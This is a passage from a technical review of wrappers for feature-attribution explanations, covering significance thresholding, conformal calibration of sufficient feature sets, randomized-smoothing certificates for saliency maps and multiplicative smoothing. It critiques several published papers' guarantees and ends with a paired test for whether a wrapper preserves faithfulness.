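If the original map is exact, e is zero and deleting scores can only raise infidelity. Deletion lowers infidelity when the deleted scores were a large enough source of error. Random masking gives scores of 0.8 and 0.6 to the lender's two features and 0.45 to a third feature that the model ignores. When the perturbations remove one feature at a time, setting the third score to zero lowers infidelity from 0.081 to 0.013.

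This improvement depends on the choice of test. The wrapper deletes the third score if the test changes that feature and reruns the model, but keeps it if the test only checks whether the average score over repeated runs differs from zero.

Low power is a further problem, because a non-significant feature may still matter. Suppose half of a prediction comes from 20 features that contribute 0.025 each, and each estimated score has a standard error of 0.025. A two-sided test at the 5% level then has a power of 17%, so on average it keeps three or four of the 20. These are mostly features whose scores noise has inflated, to about 2.5 times the true contribution on average. Even so, the kept scores add up to only about 0.21 on average, instead of 0.5. The thresholded map therefore makes the prediction seem to depend on far fewer features than it does.

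Correcting for many features reduces power further. For a feature whose contribution is three times its standard error, power is 85% in a single test but 32% after a Bonferroni correction for 100 features. More runs or draws can restore power when the uncertainty comes from sampling, but not when it comes from noise in a single scan.

The main experiments by Miwa and colleagues and by Nishino and colleagues measure false positives and power, but do not compare infidelity or deletion scores before and after thresholding. They therefore do not show whether thresholding makes real maps more or less faithful. Marking the significant features on the full map avoids the risk of making it less faithful.

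## Selecting features that are sufficient for the prediction

Deleting non-significant scores can remove features that the prediction needs, because the wrapper doesn't check what the model predicts from the features that remain. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (Alkhatib and Lowry, 2025) instead proposes a wrapper that keeps the features a base explainer ranks highest, and uses calibration images to work out how many the model needs to predict the same class.

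In this method, a set of features is sufficient if the model predicts the same class from those features alone. This is a weaker requirement than that the output drop only slightly. If the lender approves every applicant with an output above 0.5, income is sufficient for the applicant at (1, 1), even though removing savings lowers the output from 1 to 0.6.

### Split conformal prediction

The wrapper relies on split conformal prediction, a general way of putting error bounds on the predictions of any model. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the basic procedure, which for a model of house prices has four steps:

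1. Fit the model on one part of the data and set aside m other houses for calibration.
2. Give each calibration house a score that measures how badly the prediction fits, such as the absolute error.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one with rank (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up, where α is the permitted error rate.
4. For a new house, report the predicted price plus or minus that score.

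With 99 calibration houses and α = 0.1, the rank is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the margin is the 90th smallest error. If the new house is exchangeable with the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it cannot exceed the margin. So the interval contains the true price with probability at least 90%.

This reasoning holds even for a poor model. Its large errors make the intervals wide, but their coverage is still at least 90%. Similarly, a coverage guarantee for explanations doesn't require the explanations to be good.

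### Calibrating how much to keep

For an explanation, the score can be the share of features that the model needs. On each calibration image, the wrapper keeps the top 1% of pixels, then the top 2%, and so on, and records the smallest share from which the model predicts the original class. Suppose the 90th smallest of 99 such shares is 35%. Then, with probability at least 90%, a new image needs no more than 35% of its pixels, so the wrapper keeps its top 35%. The calibration images don't need correct explanations, because the wrapper only compares the model's predictions with each other.

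Alkhatib and Lowry calibrate a threshold on the scores instead of a share, so the size of the selection varies between images. They test four versions, which they call conformity functions:

| Conformity function | What the wrapper calibrates | What it keeps in a new image |
|---|---|---|
| Pixelwise | A score threshold | Every pixel that reaches the threshold |
| Super-pixels | A score threshold | Every patch of similar pixels in which enough pixels reach the threshold |
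| Scaled values | A threshold for maps rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | Patches, as above |
| Summed values | A total of scores | The highest-scoring pixels, up to that total |

The published code divides an image into about 50 patches and by default keeps a patch if at least 100 of its pixels reach the threshold. All four versions set the excluded pixels to zero, which is the average colour of the training set because the images are normalized.

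The paper's formulas contain two small errors. With 99 calibration images and a 10% error rate, the printed rule allows a threshold that only 89 of them meet, which guarantees 89% coverage instead of 90%. With the paper's calibration sets of 936 to 3,188 images, the difference is only about 0.1 percentage points. The second error is in the summed version, which adds absolute scores during calibration but signed scores for a new image, so the totals are not comparable for maps with negative scores.

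### Selection sizes and measured fidelity

Alkhatib and Lowry explained ResNet-50 classifiers on six image datasets with 2 to 102 classes. They used five base explainers: the gradient (called Saliency), the gradient multiplied by the input (InputXGradient), KernelSHAP, GradientSHAP (a gradient-based approximation), and FastSHAP (a neural network trained to estimate Shapley values quickly). They define fidelity as the percentage of test images for which the selection preserves the model's prediction. Each cell below gives the average percentage of the image kept, then the fidelity, for scaled values with a 95% target.

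| Dataset | FastSHAP | GradientSHAP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals 10 | 26.8 / 94.1 | 59.2 / 94.6 | 58.3 / 93.6 | 94.4 / 94.8 |
| Dogs and Cats | 28.3 / 94.3 | 30.8 / 90.1 | 30.5 / 91.3 | 95.7 / 95.8 |
| Imagenette | 33.7 / 96.5 | 38.4 / 94.0 | 47.9 / 94.6 | 95.0 / 95.5 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 54.7 / 91.2 | 67.8 / 91.0 | 68.9 / 91.8 | 95.3 / 95.5 |
| Flowers 102 | 90.0 / 91.3 | 87.3 / 91.4 | 83.7 / 90.0 | 95.7 / 95.7 |

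The sixth dataset, of playing cards, is left out because its fidelity figures for four explainers match FastSHAP's figures at four confidence levels, which looks like a copying error.

FastSHAP gave the smallest selections on every dataset except Flowers 102, where it kept 90% of the image. A selection that large gives a user little information about which parts of the image the model relied on.

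Fidelity was below the 95% target in 71 of the 100 results, which cover five datasets, five explainers and four conformity functions. Chance cannot explain the larger gaps, because the combined sampling error from the calibration and test images has a standard deviation below one percentage point on each dataset. The pixelwise version did particularly badly, preserving 86.9% of predictions with FastSHAP on Animals 10 and 78.8% with InputXGradient on Flowers 102.

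### When adding features reverses the prediction

The likely cause is that adding pixels to a sufficient selection can change the prediction. Suppose a model predicts "dog" from the top 20% of a photograph's pixels. The next 10% include part of a cat, and the prediction changes to "cat". At 40%, enough of the dog is visible for the model to predict "dog" again, as it does for every larger share. The wrapper records that this image needs 20%. If the calibrated share is 30%, the image counts as covered, but the model predicts "cat" from the selection the user sees.

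Alkhatib and Lowry state in their theorem that the wrapper rarely excludes a feature that is important for preserving the prediction. Their ranking argument proves only that, with the stated probability, the selection contains the smallest sufficient set. The selection itself may not be sufficient. On Flowers 102, the summed version with InputXGradient kept 99% of each image but preserved only 73.2% of the predictions, possibly because pixels with strongly negative scores rank last, as in ROAR, so the wrapper blanks them first.

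*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends conformal prediction to control an expected loss. For feature selection, this loss is 1 if the selection changes the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. The guarantee requires that the loss never increases as the selection grows. The paper proves that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum.

The paper also gives a remedy, replacing each loss with one that never increases. For explanations, this means recording the smallest share such that the prediction survives at that share and every larger one. The dog photograph then needs 40% instead of 20%. Such a share always exists because the whole image preserves the prediction. The ranking argument now covers the selection the user sees, but selections are larger and calibration takes more model calls, since the wrapper can no longer stop at the first success.

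The wrapper can also count failures at the share it will use. With 99 images and a 10% error rate, it would choose the smallest share at which no more than nine predictions change. This approach needs a different proof when predictions can reverse. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) bases its proof on stability, meaning the calibrated setting depends little on any single example. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) instead bounds how far the expected loss can exceed its target.

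Users can also choose a stricter target and measure the fidelity on separate images. The table shows FastSHAP's results on Animals 10.

| Target | Pixelwise: image kept | Pixelwise: fidelity | Super-pixels: image kept | Super-pixels: fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 83.4% | 95.2% | 49.0% | 97.4% |
| 95% | 30.2% | 86.9% | 24.4% | 93.0% |
| 90% | 16.6% | 79.8% | 17.5% | 88.2% |
| 85% | 11.8% | 74.3% | 14.2% | 84.4% |

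The pixelwise version has to keep more than four-fifths of the image to preserve 95% of predictions. Keeping whole patches achieves higher fidelity with about half of the image.

### Coverage with a random ranking

Coverage alone cannot show that an explainer is good. Suppose the target is to preserve the prediction 90% of the time, and a classifier's decision depends on one of ten features. A good explainer ranks that feature first, so the wrapper needs to keep only one. A random ranking is equally likely to put it in any position, so the wrapper has to keep nine. If the decision depends on two features, nine randomly chosen features include both only 80% of the time, so the wrapper has to keep all ten. Both explainers reach the target, but the random one does so only because the wrapper keeps nearly every feature.

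The size of the selection is therefore a useful measure of how good the ranking is. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) uses the number of features needed as a proxy for the ranking's accuracy, without conformal calibration. It adds features in order of importance until they are sufficient, meaning that every instance in the dataset with the same values for those features gets the same prediction.

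The average size of the selection can also be misleading. With KernelSHAP and scaled values on Imagenette, the share of the image kept had a mean of 0.950 and a standard deviation of 0.219. A share with mean p has a standard deviation of at most √(p(1 − p)), and it reaches this limit only if every value is 0 or 1. Here the limit is 0.218, which matches the reported figure up to rounding, so the wrapper must have kept nearly everything or nearly nothing in almost every image. A procedure that ignored the explainer and returned the whole image 95% of the time and nothing otherwise would have about the same average size and fidelity. Thresholding KernelSHAP's scores therefore seems to have worked badly, but we can't tell from this result whether the scores ranked the features well.

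A selection can also be small because of the model, for example when the model gives every input the same label. Comparing sizes is fair only when the selections come from the same model, treat excluded features the same way, and have similar fidelity. On Dogs and Cats, FastSHAP kept 18.9% of the image and preserved 88.7% of predictions with the pixelwise version, but kept 28.3% and preserved 94.3% with scaled values.

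### Average coverage and individual images

The guarantee holds only on average over images. Suppose a classifier labels a blank image "dog". It may then need hardly any pixels to label a photograph of a dog "dog". If half the photographs show dogs and half show cats, an overall coverage of 95% could mean 100% for dogs and 90% for cats.

Calibrating each predicted class separately would give 95% coverage within each class. This is Mondrian conformal prediction, which *Conformal Prediction via Regression-as-Classification* (2024) describes as making the guarantee conditional on a discrete attribute of the input. Separate calibration needs more data, because a 95% target requires at least 19 calibration images per class. Flowers 102 has 1,568 calibration images for 102 classes, an average of about 15 per class, so the wrapper would have to return the whole image for many classes.

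The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. With 99 images and the 90th smallest score, coverage varies across calibration sets with a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so an unlucky user might get 85%.

A more serious problem is that the images or applicants to be explained may differ from those used for calibration. Suppose a lender calibrates on all applicants but explains only refusals. If it refuses 10% of applicants, the method could achieve 90% coverage overall and still fail on every refusal. Calibrating on refused applicants would fix this. New cameras or a different mix of customers can break exchangeability in the same way, and retraining the model requires a new calibration.

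Some conformal methods reweight the calibration examples to correct for a known shift. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) puts intervals around the Shapley values of whole data sources, such as text or images, and gives guarantees for those intervals under a shift. These guarantees hold only if the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same.

Anyone with access to the model can check sufficiency by running the model on the selected pixels and seeing whether the class changes, whereas a predicted house price cannot be checked before the sale. If the class changes, they can add pixels until the original class returns, which happens at the latest when the whole image is restored. Adding 1% of the pixels at a time takes at most 100 model calls and guarantees sufficiency for that image and replacement colour. Calibration avoids these calls,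 so it is most useful when explanations must be fast or when the user cannot query the model.

### What replaces the missing features

Even a direct check establishes sufficiency only for the removal method it uses. For the lender's applicant at (1, 1), whether savings alone is sufficient depends on what replaces income. Suppose half of all applicants have an income of 0 and half have an income of 1.

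| Replacement for income | Output | Approved? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | No |
| The average, 0.5 | 0.6 | Yes |
| A randomly chosen applicant's income | 0.2 or 1 | Half the time |

*Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) uses a definition closer to the last row. The predicted class must stay the same with high probability when the other features are sampled from their distribution given the selected ones. If the required probability is 90%, savings are not sufficient by that definition.

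Alkhatib and Lowry also describe random replacements, but they choose a fixed baseline because it is simple and works with many explainers. In their abstract, they call the selected features sufficient "regardless of the information carried by the excluded features". The calibration doesn't support such a broad claim, because it tests only one replacement colour.

A sufficient set may also leave out much of what the model used. In a photograph of two dogs, either dog might be enough for the prediction, so a selection that shows only one would pass the test. The selection also drops the original scores, so two selected regions look equally important even if one has ten times the score of the other. Features that lowered the output may be missing too. Marking the selection on the full map avoids this loss, as it does for significant features.

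### Intervals calibrated against another explanation

Conformal prediction can also bound the difference between two explanations. *Approximating Score-based Explanation Techniques Using Conformal Regression* (Alkhatib, Boström and colleagues, 2023) trains a regression model to imitate an explainer, so that users don't have to run the explainer on every new input. In the experiments, the explainer is TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for models built from decision trees. The calibration score for each feature is the absolute difference between the regression model's score and TreeSHAP's. The resulting interval contains TreeSHAP's score for a new input with 95% probability.

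The interval is for TreeSHAP's score, not the model's response to a change in the feature. A reference explainer that always returned the same scores would again get perfect intervals. But when the reference is faithful, a narrow interval limits the error added by imitating it. If each of ten scores is within 0.02 of the reference, the two explanations' predictions for removing all ten features differ by at most 0.2.

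On 30 tabular datasets, the simplest version with tree-based regression models produced intervals with average widths between 1.2% and 19.3% of the range of TreeSHAP's scores. Neural networks produced much wider intervals. On a dataset about customers who cancel a service, their average interval was 25 times as wide as the range, so a user would learn nothing from it despite the coverage guarantee. Versions that didn't estimate each input's difficulty were significantly faster than TreeSHAP, but those that estimated it from nearby examples were significantly slower.

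Each interval covers one feature. If the errors for ten features are independent, all ten intervals are correct only about 60% of the time. Alkhatib, Boström and Johansson (2024), in *Estimating Quality of Approximated Shapley Values Using Conformal Prediction*, therefore put one interval around the similarity between a whole approximated explanation and the exact Shapley values, and tested this on 20 public datasets. The user can reject an explanation if the predicted similarity is low.

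*Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues, 2025) combines the same two tools, using ideas from game theory to work out how much each feature contributes to the uncertainty of a prediction rather than to measure the uncertainty of an attribution.

A high similarity in the 2024 method shows that a fast approximation is close to the Shapley values, but it then shares the limits that Bilodeau and colleagues proved for SHAP.

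## Certifying that an explanation is stable

A stability certificate covers every change to a single input up to a stated size, including changes chosen by an attacker, whereas a conformal guarantee holds on average over many inputs. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that an imperceptible change to an image can drastically alter its heatmap while the prediction stays the same. Averaging the heatmap over noisy copies of the image often makes it harder to alter this way, but only a certificate can rule out such alterations.

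### From a vote share to a radius

Most of these certificates rely on randomized smoothing, which researchers first developed to protect classifiers from attack. The method adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, records the class that the classifier predicts for each noisy copy, and returns the most common one. This vote defines a new, smoothed classifier. With two classes, if the winner would get a share p of an unlimited number of votes, the smoothed prediction cannot change within a distance of

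R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the input values. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal variable falls below with probability p, so it is 0 for p = 0.5 and 1.64 for p = 0.95.

The formula describes the worst case, in which the winner's share of the vote falls as fast as possible. This happens when all the noisy copies that vote for the winner lie on one side of a flat boundary and the input moves straight towards that boundary. If p is 0.95, the boundary is 1.64σ away, and the vote is tied when the input reaches it.

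Nobody can count unlimited votes, so the method needs a lower bound on p. Suppose σ is 0.15 and 95 of 100 noisy copies vote for the same class:

1. The observed share is 0.95, but part of that could be luck.
2. An exact binomial bound puts the true share at 0.845 or more, with 99.9% confidence.
3. Φ⁻¹(0.845) is about 1.01.
4. The certified radius is 0.15 × 1.01, or about 0.15.

Using the observed share would have given a radius of 0.25, which 100 votes are too few to justify. If 950 of 1,000 copies agreed, the radius would be about 0.22. The certificate guarantees that the winner stays the same within the radius, but its margin can shrink. In this example, the winner's share could already fall from 0.845 to 0.64 at a distance of 0.10.

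### Certifying a heatmap pixel by pixel

Earlier work certified one number per image. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), for example, bounded how much the set of highest-scoring pixels could change. Anani and colleagues certify each pixel separately. They treat a heatmap as a segmentation, a map that assigns every pixel to a class, so that they can use a smoothing method that Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) developed for segmentation networks. The wrapper has four steps:

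1. Add noise to the image 100 times and run the base explainer on every noisy copy.
2. In each of the 100 maps, mark the K% of pixels with the highest scores as important and the rest as unimportant.
3. For each pixel, count the votes for "important" and "unimportant".
4. Certify the majority label if its true share is above a threshold τ, with high confidence. Otherwise abstain, which leaves the pixel grey.

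The threshold τ fixes the radius in advance, as R = σΦ⁻¹(τ). With the default settings of τ = 0.75 and σ = 0.15, the radius is 0.10. Repeating steps 2 to 4 for several values of K and overlaying the results gives a coarse ranking of the pixels.

A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so some will pass by luck unless the test corrects for their number. Anani and colleagues make this correction with the procedure from Fischer and colleagues. For a single pixel, 89 of 100 votes are enough to establish a share above 0.75 with 99.9% confidence. With a Bonferroni correction, each pixel needs 96 votes to give the same confidence in all the pixels together.

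The number of noisy copies also limits how strict the threshold can be. When Anani and colleagues raised τ to 0.95, the certified share of every method dropped to zero. With 100 copies, even a unanimous vote could not certify a pixel at that threshold, because a pixel with a true share of 0.95 gets a unanimous vote 0.6% of the time, more than the permitted error rate of 0.1%. Certification would take at least 135 copies for one pixel and 346 with the Bonferroni correction.

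Within the radius, the certificate rules out a switch from important to unimportant, but not a switch to grey. A pixel with a share of 0.76 at the original image could have a share of 0.51 near the edge of the radius, where the wrapper would abstain. The theorem that Anani and colleagues quote, that the certified label stays the same everywhere within the radius, is therefore slightly too strong.

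### How much the radius covers

If colour values run from 0 to 1, one brightness step in an ordinary image file is 1/255. A radius of 0.10 then allows one-step changes to about 650 of the image's 150,528 colour values. Changing all 150,528 by one step would move the image a distance of about 1.5, well outside the largest radius in the experiments, 0.22.

With σ = 0.15, a typical noisy copy used in the vote lies at a distance of about 58 from the original, nearly 600 times the certified radius. The certified map therefore depends on images very different from the original, even though the certificate covers only images almost identical to it.

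Voting over noisy copies can remove correct information. Take a model that outputs the larger of two features, with an input of (1, 0.95). The gradient is (1, 0), which correctly shows that only the first feature affects the output here, since removing the second changes nothing. But with σ = 0.15, the second feature is larger in 41% of noisy copies. The first feature therefore gets only 59% of the votes for "more important", and the wrapper abstains on both. If the explanation at the input is correct but unusual for its neighbourhood, the vote can even certify the opposite label, which is worse than abstaining because it is false.

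The certificate also does not account for the model's prediction. If the prediction changes within the radius, a pixel's certified label still cannot change, even though a faithful explanation might have to.

### Twelve explainers on five networks

Anani and colleagues tested the wrapper on 12 explainers and five ImageNet classifiers: three residual networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-152 and Wide ResNet-50-2), the older convolutional network VGG-11, and the transformer ViT-B/16. They used 100 photographs that two of the networks classified with high confidence. Each explainer scored either the input pixels or the last layer that still has a spatial layout. They enlarged the maps from that layer to the size of the image. Two explainers, CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), had no version for the transformer. LRP passes the network's output backwards layer by layer, dividing each unit's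 share among the units that fed it.

The experiments measured three properties:

- The certified share is the percentage of pixels with either label, important or unimportant.
- The localization test joins four photographs of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid and explains the prediction of one class. The score is the fraction of certified important pixels that fall in the correct quarter, so chance gives 0.25.
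- The deletion test removes the certified important pixels in steps, starting with those certified at the smallest K, and records the network's confidence in the class.

| Explainer | Certified share | Localization | Confidence after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE, input layer | Highest | High, near perfect at K = 10% | Steep early drop |
| LRP, input layer | Second highest | High, near perfect at K = 10% | Steep early drop |
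| Gradient, input layer | Near zero | High | Smaller early drop than RISE and LRP |
| Grad-CAM, input layer | Low | Near or below chance | Smallest drop |
| Gradient and Guided Backpropagation, final layer | Highest | Near chance | Steep drop |

The table summarizes the results for ResNet-18. Anani and colleagues conclude that RISE and LRP have the best balance of the three properties, and RISE also did well on the transformer. RISE may have an advantage in this kind of test because each of its maps averages over 6,000 masks enlarged from a 6 × 6 grid, and smooth, coarse maps vary less under noise. RISE also needs a lot of computation here, since 100 noisy copies with 6,000 masks each require 600,000 model calls per image.

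The certified share measures only repeatability. Suppose an explainer draws a new random ranking for every noisy copy. With K = 10%, each pixel lands outside the top tenth in 90% of the maps, which is above the 75% threshold. With enough copies, the wrapper would therefore certify every pixel as unimportant, giving this useless explainer a certified share of 100%.

Abstaining can raise the localization score. With K = 50%, half of the grid counts as important, but the correct image fills only a quarter of it. An explainer with every pixel certified can therefore score at most 0.5, while one with ten certified pixels, all in the correct quarter, scores 1. On two of the larger residual networks, the gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients had the highest localization scores at the input layer, and almost none of their pixels were certified. Lowering K to 10% removes the 0.5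 limit, which may explain part of the improvement at that setting.

The deletion comparison has a related weakness, because each step removes however many pixels the wrapper certified. RISE and LRP had the most certified pixels at the input layer, so their first step could remove more of the image than that of a method with hardly any. Some of their steeper drop may come from the number of pixels removed rather than the choice of pixels. Removing the same number of pixels for every method, with a random set as a control, would separate the two effects.

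A good deletion score can be misleading. The final-layer maps from the gradient and Guided Backpropagation do well on deletion and certified share but carry almost no information about the prediction. Both methods produce almost the same grid pattern whatever the image contains. The pattern hardly varies under noise, so its certified share is very high, but it localizes almost at random. Deleting it still sharply reduced the network's confidence. Anani and colleagues suspect that cutting a regular grid of holes into the image disrupts the network without removing the relevant evidence.

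### Were certified maps compared with the originals?

The abstract of *Pixel-level Certified Explanations* calls the certified attributions faithful. The supporting deletion experiment compares certified maps from different explainers. It omits those explainers' uncertified maps, so it can show that certified RISE did better than certified Grad-CAM, but not whether certification made RISE more or less faithful.

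Only the localization results compare scores before and after certification. On ResNet-18, most gradient-based and activation-based methods scored higher after certification at the input layer. Anani and colleagues suggest that the wrapper rejects false evidence outside the correct quarter. At the final layer, only RISE improved, and the others stayed about the same.

Even this comparison mixes the effect of voting and certification with the effect of reducing the map to important and unimportant pixels. The original score adds up the positive attribution in the correct quarter, so one pixel with a very high attribution can dominate it. The certified score counts pixels and ignores their values. That reduction alone might therefore change the result. Localization is also only indirect evidence of faithfulness, because a network's score for one class may depend on what the other three quarters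 contain.

### A similarity bound for uniformly smoothed maps

Researchers have also tried to certify a wrapper's averaged scores themselves. In *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, Wang and Kong (2024) average an explainer's maps over points drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r around the input. They then bound the cosine similarity between this average and the average at a nearby point. A similarity of 1 means that the two averaged maps point in the same direction, and −1 means that they point in opposite directions.

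If the input moves by less than 2r, the old and new balls overlap, and the overlap contributes equally to both averages. Only the parts covered by one ball can make a difference. Let c be the length of the original averaged map, M the greatest possible length of a single map, V the volume of one ball, and U the total volume that only one of the two balls covers. The averaged map can then change by at most a = MU/V, and the theorem states that the cosine similarity is at least

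c/√(c² + a²)

This bound is incorrect. It would hold if the worst possible change were at right angles to the original map, but a change that points partly backwards turns the map further. The smallest possible cosine is √(1 − a²/c²) if a is less than c. If a is greater than c, the argument gives no positive bound.

A model with one feature is enough for a counterexample. Suppose its output rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0, stays flat until x = 1 and falls back to 0 at x = 2. With r = 1, the gradient averages 0.5 around x = 0 and −0.5 around x = 1. The formula gives a lower bound of 0.45 for the cosine similarity between these two averages, but the actual value is −1.

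An averaged map cannot be longer than M, so a is less than c only if the two balls share more than half their volume. In high dimensions, this requires a radius many times the size of the perturbation, about 21 times for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit and about 290 times for an ImageNet photograph. The ratio of radius to perturbation size is never more than 7 in the similarity bounds that Wang and Kong report for these datasets, so the corrected argument guarantees none of those bounds.

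They attacked each MNIST input 20 times, giving 200,000 attacked images per setting, and found no violation of the bound. This suggests that the maps resist that attack, but it does not certify that they are stable. On CIFAR-10, smoothing Integrated Gradients raised the rank correlation between maps before and after an attack from 0.17 to 0.38 for an ordinary network, but lowered it for three networks trained to resist attacks, in one case from 0.78 to 0.76.

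Unlike Anani and colleagues, Wang and Kong compare wrapped and unwrapped maps with the same score. On 5,000 ImageNet examples, smoothing barely changed the localization score of Integrated Gradients, from 0.402 to 0.409. They do not test infidelity or deletion.

### Making the classifier smooth under masking

Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, modify the classifier to make its predictions stable, whereas the certificates discussed so far leave it unchanged. They work with explanations that select a set of features, and ask whether adding a few features to that set could change the class the classifier predicts from it.

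For an arbitrary neural network, establishing with certainty that an explanation is stable requires testing every possible set of features that could be added to it. Multiplicative smoothing (MuS) avoids this search by replacing the classifier with a smoothed version. The smoothed classifier keeps each feature with probability λ and sets it to zero otherwise, runs the original classifier on the masked input, and averages the class probabilities over many such masks.

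Adding one feature to the selection can affect this average only through the masks that keep the feature, which make up a fraction λ of the total. Each class probability therefore changes by at most λ. After r additions, the leading class can have lost at most λr and its closest rival can have gained at most λr, so the leader stays ahead as long as r is less than

(probability of the leading class − probability of the runner-up)/(2λ)

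If λ is 1/8 and the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the result is 2.4, so adding any one or two features cannot change the prediction. The same formula, applied to the full input, certifies how many unselected features one can remove.

Ordinary additive noise works less well for this purpose because it can change an excluded feature's mask value from zero to something else. This exposes some of the information that the mask should hide from the classifier.

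The gap between two probabilities is at most 1, so r cannot exceed 1/(2λ). With λ = 1/2 the certificate covers at most one feature, and with λ = 1/8 it covers at most four. Xue and colleagues divide each image into 64 patches, so four patches are about 6% of the image. With λ = 1/8, the classifier receives an average of eight patches at a time. The certificate is also conservative, since many selections withstood changes to as much as half of the image in a search for additions that change the prediction.

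MuS has two practical drawbacks. Xue and colleagues choose the masks so that 64 of them give the exact average, which makes the certificate deterministic rather than a statistical estimate, but each prediction then takes 64 model calls. Accuracy also falls as λ gets smaller. The loss was largest for ResNet-50, while the two transformers, one for images and one for text, were more robust to missing features. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned each network on masked inputs for five epochs before smoothing. MuS can run without this step, but the reported accuracy is for the fine-tuned networks, not for MuS wrapped around an unmodified model.

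### Explaining one classifier and using another

A MuS certificate describes the smoothed classifier, which can lead to different decisions from the original. The lender's model, f(x₁, x₂) = 0.6x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.2x₁x₂, outputs 1 for the applicant at (1, 1). With λ = 1/2, masking leaves each of the first two terms intact half the time, but the product term only a quarter of the time, so the smoothed output is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.45. If the lender approves applicants with an output above 0.5, it would approve this applicant using the original model but refuse them using the smoothed one.

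The explanation can change as well, because masking weakens interactions more than it weakens the effects of single features. Take a model with three features and an output of 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂x₃, and explain the input (1, 1, 1) with SHAP:

| Classifier | Output | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂x₃ | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Smoothed, λ = 1/2 | 0.15x₁ + 0.175x₂x₃ | 0.15 | 0.0875 | 0.0875 |

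The first feature is the least important to the original model and the most important to the smoothed one. Each explanation gives the exact SHAP values for its own classifier. An organization that makes its decisions with the smoothed classifier can use the second row and the certificate together. If it makes them with the original, the second row describes a model that wasn't used for the decisions, which can also happen with MCal.

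MuS can certify any selection of features, including one made by running the explainer on the original classifier. Explaining the original classifier does not fully solve the problem, though, because the certificate still concerns the smoothed classifier's predictions when someone adds features to that selection.

### Certifying the original classifier by sampling

The sampling certificate from Jin and colleagues needs no smoothing because it tests random additions to the selection on the original classifier. Their stability rate is the share of additions that preserve the predicted class.

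| | Multiplicative smoothing | Sampling certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier it describes | Smoothed | Original |
| What it guarantees | No addition of up to r features changes the class | At least a stated share of such additions keep the class |
| Largest possible r | 1/(2λ) | No limit |
| Effect on accuracy | Lower accuracy with more smoothing | None |
| Model calls | 64 for each prediction | 59 or 738 for each certificate, at 5% error and 95% confidence |

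Estimating the stability rate takes 738 calls, and certifying what Jin and colleagues call hard stability takes 59. If 59 random additions all preserve the class, then with 95% confidence no more than 5% of all additions change it. The certificate therefore permits exceptions, despite its name. In their image experiments, the explanation selects 49 of 196 patches, which leaves about 530,000 ways to add one, two or three more. A selection could meet the 5% standard even if about 26,000 of those additions changed the prediction, and an attacker needs only one of them.

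Sampling also gives very little weight to the smallest additions. Only 147 of the 530,000 possibilities add a single patch. Even if the prediction changed for every one of them, the stability rate for up to three patches could still be 99.97%. Users who care about single additions should certify them separately or try all 147.

Jin and colleagues report that their certificates are stronger than those from MuS, which cover at most 1/(2λ) features. The sampling method does cover much larger additions, but it certifies stability for most additions, while MuS certifies it for all of them, so the two results are not directly comparable. In the MuS paper, Xue and colleagues call the loss of accuracy from smoothing small, while Jin and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, call the trade-off severe.

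On images, selections from LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than those from gradient-based methods, and all did better than random selections. The differences were much less clear for RoBERTa, a language model. Jin and colleagues also found that mild smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, generally raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. They support this with a theorem that smoothing shrinks the gap between 1 and a lower bound on the stability rate by a factor of λ. The theorem assumes that the distance to the decision boundary stays the same, but smoothing can change it, and for the lender's applicant shrinks it from 0.5 to 0.05. Mild smoothing also brings back the problem of explaining a different classifier.

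The sampling certificate describes the original classifier, but it does not test faithfulness. The stability rate compares predictions from the enlarged selection with the prediction from the selection alone, not with the prediction for the whole input. Suppose a network labels a photograph "sea turtle", but the selected patches show only the reef behind the animal, and from those the network predicts "coral reef". If adding a few more patches rarely changes that prediction, the selection has a high stability rate even though it does not support the prediction it should explain. Comparing the class predicted from the selection with the class predicted from the full image would catch this error and requires only one more model call.

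## Testing whether a wrapper preserved faithfulness

Anani and colleagues call their certified maps faithful, but their deletion test doesn't include the uncertified maps. Showing that a wrapper preserved faithfulness requires comparing explanations with and without it, on the same model and inputs. It also requires a limit on how much faithfulness the wrapper may lose, because most wrappers change the scores at least a little.

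### A paired test in eight steps

1. Fix the model, the inputs and the class to explain. The inputs should resemble those that will need explanations, such as refused loan applications.
2. Before computing any scores, write down the metrics, the removal operators and the margin. A removal operator is the rule for replacing a removed feature, for example with black or with a blur. The margin is the largest average loss of faithfulness that would still count as preservation.
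3. Compute the base explanation and the wrapped explanation for every input. If either one uses random sampling, repeat it and average the metric over the runs.
4. Compare the same number of features from both explanations.
5. Score both on the deployed model, even if the wrapper uses a smoothed or recalibrated one.
6. Add two controls: a random ranking of the features, and a random base explainer put through the same wrapper.
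7. Subtract the base score from the wrapped score for each input, and test whether the average loss is below the margin.
8. Report the share of inputs that the wrapper made worse, and the computing cost.

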